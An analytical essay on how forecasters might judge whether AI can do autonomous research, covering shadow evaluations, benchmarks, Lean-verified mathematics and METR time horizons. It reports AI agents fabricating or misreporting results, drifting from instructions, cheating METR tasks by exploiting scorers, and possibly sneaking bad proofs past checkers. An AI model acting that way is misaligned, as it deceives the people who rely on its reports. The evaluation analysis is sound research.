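- Uncreative responses to criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never once recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
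- Failure to abandon dead ends. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither agent went back and tried a fundamentally different approach.
- Poor awareness of resources. The runs cost $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another bad review.
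- Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from NeurIPS.

Better software could probably fix the last two. Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by repeating the TabPFN trial with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and adding a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was a clear improvement. But the research was not much better overall, because the experiments were still too small and the agent made no novel contribution.

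### How much two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate. A system that succeeds 30% of the time, the surveyed colleagues' median estimate, would fail two independent trials 0.7² = 49% of the time, so the outcome should hardly have surprised them. The probability that such a system fails every trial drops below 5% only after nine trials. At the same 5% threshold, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

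But the reviews provide more information than a count of two failures. The scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 were well short of success, and the same weaknesses appeared in both main runs, two pilot runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that those systems had a common problem with open-ended work, but much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed on, say, 50 varied questions, some of them easier than these two.

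The graders had reasons to be harsh. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had their own approaches to the same problems, and they were also co-authors of the evaluation. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote in a side note that it "basically misses the point of our paper". An independent reviewer would not have had a paper of their own to compare it with. The core team is also known for believing that runaway superintelligence from self-improving AI is not imminent, and it discloses this as a possible bias.

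Most of the criticisms don't depend on that, however. Anyone can check that a paper is too long, that a dataset is artificial or that six failed methods don't prove a general claim. A bigger weakness is that nobody gave human researchers outside the original teams the same questions, six days and budget, so the trials don't show how many competent people would also have failed. Independent experts could instead grade the agent's paper alongside the human one without knowing which was which, although the AI's writing style might reveal which one it wrote.

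People also stepped in three times. They repaired the bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. None of this contributed a scientific idea, but a forecasting question that forbids all contact would have disqualified both papers, regardless of how graders rated them. A question writer would do better to explicitly allow technical repairs and settle everything else in advance.

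Other features of the trials could produce a false NO. The agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. If companies keep their best research agents for themselves, outside trials will only be able to test weaker ones.

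Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choices in concurrent work on the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Ahmed's team used specialised research agents and had experts compare the results with other people's papers. The experts were not defending their own approach, but the papers were already public, so an agent might have known or found the answers.

### Newer agents on unpublished questions

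AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* announces further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The core team does not seem to have published any results from these evaluations as of early October 2026.

The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown*, a study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also specified the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote 15 papers. The agents knew the conditions, had the original code and data, and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

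This is much stronger evidence about the success rate. If an agent met the full standard 30% of the time, it would fail all 15 questions only about 0.5% of the time. A 10% success rate is still plausible, since an agent with that rate would fail all 15 about 21% of the time.

The standard was very strict, however, because a paper had to pass every item on its checklist. If a checklist has 30 items and a good paper has a 95% chance of passing each one independently, the paper will pass all of them only 21% of the time. Even so, an agent that always wrote good papers should pass about three times in 15 attempts, so a score of zero is still informative. The grader was also an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, though scientists had reviewed and edited the checklists.

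The two studies had different findings on whether agents report their work honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in their final papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught each case. Lee and colleagues failed 114 of their 135 papers on integrity, most often because a paper claimed work that was never done or contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. Part of the difference between the studies may come from Lee and colleagues' checklist, which also fails a paper when its text and code don't match. A question about AI research should therefore require the code and logs, since a paper can look sound to someone who hasn't seen them.

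Even newer models have not obviously solved the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. These tasks are a less direct test than an unpublished research question, but the results make it harder to blame the earlier failures entirely on old models.

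### Can blind peer review do better?

Reviewers can't hold AI authorship against a paper if they don't know about it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes three papers that a system from the company Sakana AI wrote in full for a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Reviewers accepted one, with a score of 6.33, and rejected the other two. The team withdrew the accepted paper, as agreed beforehand. Workshops generally have a lower bar than the main conference, so the accepted paper shows only that an AI system can produce modest research.

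The company Intology reported a more impressive success for its system Zochi, which got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. But Kirgis and colleagues describe the human role inconsistently. In one passage, people only helped prepare the manuscript, while in another they also took part in the internal review and the rebuttal, the written reply to the referees' objections. A rebuttal can change whether a paper is accepted, and writing one takes a good understanding of the research, so a resolver would need to know which description is right before counting Zochi as autonomous.

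Peer review also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100 and they disagree on 25, each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, which is about half of its total.

A developer can take advantage of this luck, because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the developer submits 20, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developer announces only the success, outsiders can't tell this system apart from one whose papers are accepted nearly every time.

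The remedy is to register every submission in advance and require several acceptances. If at least five of 20 papers must be accepted, a system with a 10% chance per paper will pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a 50% chance will pass more than 99% of the time.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows that registering runs in advance is practical. Before five runs of an autonomous research system, the team fixed the models, settings and limits, and recorded a digital fingerprint of every file. It promised to report every run it started, whatever the result. The team's log also separates requests for permission from advice about the research, a distinction needed for any limit on interventions.

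Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which people picked broad themes and AI agents picked the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies.

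The agents had more freedom here than in the shadow evaluations, so the low novelty is informative. The high score for rigour is harder to trust. The same project found that text-only reviews missed flaws that appeared when someone ran the code, and language models seem to have produced at least some of the ratings. A conference reviewer with only a few hours could easily miss the same flaws.

### What a fixed score leaves out

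Most tests of AI research use a program instead of human graders to score the results, which makes them cheap and easy to repeat. RE-Bench gives agents seven research engineering problems, MLE-Bench enters them in 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, and PostTrainBench has them improve small language models within a time limit. Agents have become very good at this kind of work, and in one case they beat the human record for training a small language model quickly.

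An agent with a fixed score to improve has fewer research decisions to make. The score defines success in advance, so the agent can keep changes that raise it and discard those that lower it. The agent doesn't need to decide which hypothesis is worth a week of work or what evidence would convince a sceptic. Dead ends are also easier to recognise, because the score stops rising.

The agent in the TabPFN trial worked without this help. A benchmark designer would have picked the test data beforehand, but here the agent had to pick it, and it built most of its case on artificially altered data. Its alarm scored 0.76 on that data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.60 on real changes. No program could have determined whether the agent should try a seventh approach after six had failed, either.

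So a high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that AI can do open-ended research. It may not even show that AI can do the narrower task unaided. For example, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard. Anyone testing whether AI can work without human input should check for notes like this before relying on a score.

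A low score would be more informative. Research nearly always includes some work of this sort, so an agent that can't improve a program with a clear target is unlikely to manage a whole project. But the best agents now score well above that level.

### Measuring research judgement on its own

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to separate research judgement from programming. It defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. The model under test acts as a Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, so its programming skill should make little difference.

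There are eight secret tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on a single GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

Their main measure is how much computing time a model saves:

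compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. The final figure is the geometric mean of the multipliers across runs and tasks.

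Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means they are rapidly getting faster at reaching a given standard. But the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

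The tasks still have a clear score, which makes them easier than most open research. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also wrote versions that hid the scoring method. On these, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts hadn't attempted the harder versions, so their results might have fallen too. Still, one would expect such drops if a visible score removes part of the researcher's work.

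The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check how much its results varied by chance. The strongest human experts measured this first, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The agents in the shadow evaluations made mistakes similar to Fable 5.1's when they rejected good ideas after one small test.

The results on novelty are harder to interpret. An AI grader examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human submissions didn't contain one either. About 92% of them tuned or combined known methods, and the rest modified one. The tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of computing, in which case they can't show whether AI is capable of it.

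TasteVal also does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. *rTaste* (2026), a concurrent benchmark, gets closer by giving agents an existing paper and letting them choose what to test next, though the agents do not choose the paper.

Opus 5.5 beat human experts on TasteVal, so a forecasting question that asked whether AI would match them there by the end of 2027 would already have resolved YES. Yet the same model failed all 15 research questions that Lee and colleagues gave it. TasteVal tests the design of efficient experiments for a fixed problem, which is only one part of producing a sound paper. If the forecasting question had been titled "Will AI match human research taste?", it would have misled most of its readers.

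### Existence, reliability or neither

The designs can settle different kinds of question:

| Design | Has AI done it once? | Does it succeed at a stated rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Yes, if there is a full record of human help | Only if developers register every submission |
| Shadow evaluation | Yes, if the original authors accept the paper | Yes, but only with many more questions |
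| Fixed-metric benchmark | No, except for verifiable tasks | No, except for verifiable tasks |
| TasteVal | No, because people choose the problem and the score | Only for designing and interpreting experiments |

Shadow evaluations seem the best of these for a deadline one or two years away. They take days, whereas a conference takes months, and the organisers can control what people contribute. One clear acceptance would show that AI can do such research at all, provided that the organisers report every attempt.

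Testing reliability requires a larger panel of papers, and those papers are hard to reuse. The personas paper became public soon after the trial, so later models can read it. To compare a 2026 agent with a 2028 agent, the organisers must either run both on new questions or assume that the old and new questions are equally difficult. Using new questions for both is much safer, but the older model must still be available.

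## Would solving open mathematical problems count?

Using open mathematical problems avoids two of the tasks that make shadow evaluations expensive. Nobody has to answer the research question beforehand, because mathematicians keep public lists of open problems. Nobody has to grade the answer by hand either, if the AI writes its proof for a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step. If a problem is open when a forecasting question starts and has a machine-checked proof by the deadline, bettors have little reason to argue about whether the proof is right, though they can still argue about almost everything else.

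### What a proof assistant checks

Nearly all the recent cases rely on Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A mathematician writes the statement of a theorem in Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and then writes the proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

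An AI system might still get a bad proof accepted. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that it could exploit anything from a real flaw in the software to contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem, which would allow it to prove any statement. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against such tricks. It compiles the submission in isolation, checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted copy and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the proof from scratch with Lean's kernel.

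Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier AI agent that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. One of the others was about the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, while a third version remains open. All of this was valid mathematics, and a resolver could have used it to justify either YES or NO.

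It helps if other people wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, well over a year before a Lean proof of it appeared.

Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from its model Astra, with Lean proofs, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. A Lean file also doesn't show whether the central idea came from the model or from a mathematician's prompt.

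### One run, two answers

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, settles most of these matters in advance. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends when it reaches $300 or 72 hours. The model has no human help and no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. An attempt succeeds if Comparator accepts a proof or a disproof.

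A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets, and Astra solved five conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

An optimist and a sceptic could both cite the official run accurately, because whether it counts as a success depends on the question. A forecasting question on whether AI would solve, without human help, an open problem worth a paper in a high-level journal would resolve YES. It would resolve NO if it instead required a model to solve at least 10% of such problems for $300 each, since the run's 2/68 is about 3%.

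Astra's 3% reflects two problems that it solved on every attempt, not a 3% chance of solving any given problem on the list. Across all of Epoch's attempts, it solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, but it solved none of the 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. Another run at the same budget would therefore probably solve the same two problems, and the score depends heavily on which problems Bloom chose. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each of the two problems, so the repeated solutions weren't all copies of one lucky argument.

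Whether a solution counts can also depend on the budget. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and doubling like this gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Other sets have a somewhat smaller largest member, but Erdős conjectured that it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. The disproof cost $405, which was over budget, so it didn't count towards the official score.

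Strictly requiring a Lean proof can cause a false NO. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The written argument took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Mathlib didn't contain. A model could find a correct proof for a benchmark problem but run out of money while formalising it.

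The problems are also being solved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 (25%) as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. Less than two months earlier, Epoch had reported five solutions. The 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of human help. Epoch can remove the solved problems and compare later models on the rest, but the rest are probably harder, so a 2028 score won't be directly comparable with Astra's 3%.

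### What outsiders have checked

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a check of the whole collection by early December.

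Even if every manuscript is correct, the figure of 722 doesn't show how reliably the model succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts. Counting only the papers that pass peer review has the same problem. After the August announcement, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many, how much human guidance the model received, or what the failures cost.

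OpenAI's most prominent claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026 and had fully formulated it in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). More than two months later, mathematicians considered the proof apparently correct but not fully vetted, according to the AFP report in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Press accounts differ on whether it settles the whole problem. Understanding AI describes the problem as solved, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a solution to part of it, which reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems working in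 parallel.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The evidence is much better for Alpöge's other announcement that day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, whose positions determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spread. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed a statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. Mint's *Two separate maths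 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and published a log. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that he tested whether the theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a sensible way to catch a faulty definition. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

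The proof is almost certainly valid, but a forecasting question about it could still resolve either way. On 22 November, the Clay Institute's website listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The rules for its prize require publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the institute to recognise the proof by 31 December 2028, a paper would have to appear by the end of 2026, and in late November Alpöge had not yet written one. A question that relied on the prize would therefore almost certainly resolve NO, while one that relied on Lean's developers would already have resolved YES. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and whether this proof counts depends on who judges it.

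A question about whether AI would solve a problem *first* would be even harder to answer. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it.

### How much did people contribute?

Besides its five levels of significance, Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* has three classes of autonomy: mainly human work, collaboration between people and AI, and essentially autonomous work.

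Two results by Claude show how the classes work in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper (Claude, 2026) that improved a bound on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line predicted by the Riemann hypothesis. The paper lists Claude as the author and credits the model with the argument. An Anthropic employee posed the problem and "guided the investigation", two mathematicians re-derived the argument, and another employee oversaw the Lean version. But Scientific American, relying on Anthropic's account, reports that people did little more than encourage the model while it tried 650 ideas that failed.

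Alpöge described months of work with Claude on November's full proof. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a step in the construction and that Alpöge admits limited mastery of some of the mathematics. He also wrote that he had set the direction of the research but Claude far outpaced him near the end.

| Stage | August result | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
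|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A person asked about the hypothesis, and Claude found a related result | Alpöge chose a famous problem |
| Finding the argument | Claude, with disputed amounts of guidance | Alpöge directed the approach, and Claude supplied major steps |
| Checking it | Claude, two mathematicians and Lean | Lean and several outside groups |
| Explaining it | Claude drafted a paper, and people set it in context | Alpöge plans to write it up |
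| Likely class | Autonomous or collaborative, depending on the guidance | Collaborative |

The Riemann proof clearly belongs at the top of DeepMind's scale of significance, but it doesn't qualify as essentially autonomous. It would fail a test that forbids all human contact or allows only approvals. Without a record of the sessions, we can't judge whether Alpöge's direction would fit into a few short instructions. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* found no publicly repeatable protocol in the published documents.

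A NO on those grounds would be little evidence of what Claude can or can't do. Alpöge can't have supplied mathematics that he doesn't yet understand, so at least some of the hardest steps must have come from the model. He may have saved it months of wasted work or made almost no difference by the end. Finding out which would require a second run without him, on a different problem because this proof is now public.

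The August result could be classed as either autonomous or collaborative, because "guided the investigation" might mean choosing between approaches or just typing "keep going". Anthropic could settle this by publishing the transcript. Until it does, Anthropic is in effect classifying its own model's result.

The First Proof project's simpler solution is to have outsiders run the AI. Its problems come from the research of mathematicians who have already found short proofs but not published them. In February 2026, OpenAI itself ran an internal model on all ten first-round problems, as *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and for seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

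The organisers ran the systems themselves, so they know exactly what people contributed, and the referees could assess novelty and exposition, which Lean can't. But mathematicians must repeat all this work for every new system. Adamczewski and Bloom also suspect that the problems may be too easy for current AI. The systems solved seven of the ten problems, far more than 3%, but a problem counted as solved if any of four systems succeeded, and people had already solved every problem with a short proof.

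### Solving a problem and choosing one

The case for counting these results as research is strong. Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve some of these problems, and good journals would have published the solutions. It would be odd to dismiss the same work as a benchmark exercise because an AI did it. A proof checker also gives an agent less guidance than the scores on most machine-learning benchmarks do. It can confirm that an intermediate step is valid, but not that the step helps solve the problem. The agent has to decide which approach to spend another day on, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made this decision badly.

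But a formal statement and a proof checker make a task much less open-ended, because they determine in advance what counts as evidence and when the work is finished. The agent in the TabPFN trial had no such criteria.

People also choose the problem, which can help the AI more than it appears to. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. After OpenAI announced its ten results, people tried older public models on some of the same problems and found that at least one of the results was within those models' reach. In these cases, people supplied the useful information that a problem was ready to be solved.

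Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures whether AI can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them and considers problem-solving secondary in his own research. By his account, a model could solve all 68 conjectures and still lack the main skill his research requires.

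The August result is a partial exception. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis it was asked about, but it recognised that a by-product was worth reporting. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. That took some judgement about what counts as a finding, although a person had picked the topic.

Theory-building may be less of a gap than choosing problems. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, Claude may have helped to build some theory while producing the proof. Nobody can tell yet, because the proof is too long and too rough. Litt considers it exceedingly likely to be correct but says that no human understands it. Mathematicians will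 have to read the argument to find out, which could easily take longer than a forecasting question stays open.

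## Can the length of task an AI completes stand in for autonomy?

Forecasters can ask about a number instead of waiting for mathematicians to read a proof. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, publishes the best-known such number, the time horizon. Forecasters can settle a question like "Will the 50% time horizon pass 100 hours by the end of 2027?" by checking METR's figure, without having to judge whether a result matters.

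Task length is reasonable to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. If so, an agent that completes longer tasks has become better at stringing steps together, which research also requires. But METR's tasks differ from research in other ways, and the measured task length will become unreliable well within the next two years.

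### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if two people finish in 8 and 18 hours, it counts as a 12-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
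2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. People then review any runs that look like cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those two success rates.

The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

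Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a chance of 80%, (t / h)ᵇ must equal 1/4, which gives:

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

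A shallow curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the success rate. With the same b, raising an agent's success rate on five-hour tasks from 50% to 60% increases its horizon from five hours to about ten.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked for six days, but that did not give them a six-day horizon. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long one. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and applies the same reasoning to searching a huge collection for a few rare items. Anthropic's enzyme search used nearly 20,000 agent-hours, but much of it was probably a search of this kind.

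When an agent has a two-hour horizon, its chance of completing a two-hour task varies by task instead of always being 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly determines which tasks an agent can do.

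### Two years of doubling

To extrapolate, forecasters assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. More recent estimates are closer to four months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 12 × 2⁶ = 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, after 24 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 129 hours, or just over three working weeks, in the same period.

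The starting point is also uncertain. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The forecast for February 2028 therefore covers a huge range:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 320 hours | 54 hours |
| 12 hours | 768 hours | 129 hours |
| 66 hours | 4,224 hours | 711 hours |

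Suppose we ask whether the horizon will reach 160 hours, roughly a working month, by 31 December 2027. Starting from 12 hours, the faster trend gets there in May 2027 and the slower one in April 2028. The answer would depend mostly on which doubling time is right, so people could give different answers even if they agree about autonomy.

The 2025 paper notes that its long-run conclusion would hold even if its absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. That is true over a decade, but a tenfold error matters a great deal over two years because it shifts the date of any threshold by 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

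Doubling the length of task an AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range some time ago, and forecasters who include it in their trend may overestimate future progress.

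It is also risky to apply the faster trend, a four-month doubling time, to work that nobody can score automatically. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### Where the measurement breaks down

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to a METR progress report (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but agents soon outgrew the larger suite too. The warning came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

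Fitting the curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate would drop to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. A forecast of 768 hours is 48 times METR's limit. Timing a person on one task of that length would take more than four months, and three successful completions would take about 2,300 hours of skilled work. A question that requires a reliable METR measurement of several hundred hours could therefore resolve NO or be annulled because nobody has built the test.

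Cheating makes task-length estimates less reliable even before the tasks run out. An agent cheats when it gets the score without doing the work, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR's task-length estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

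The same runs can give very different results depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly on eight, failing six and cheating on six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the curve is shallow, a modest difference in success rate can produce a large difference in the horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5's b, raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to about 75% is enough to raise the horizon from 11 to 71 hours.

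A question with a threshold of 24 hours would resolve NO on the lowest figure for Sol and YES on the other two. None of the scoring rules is obviously right for measuring capability, since an agent that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly. But for research without human input, counting cheating as failure seems best, because anyone who has to check whether the agent faked its result is doing an important part of the work.

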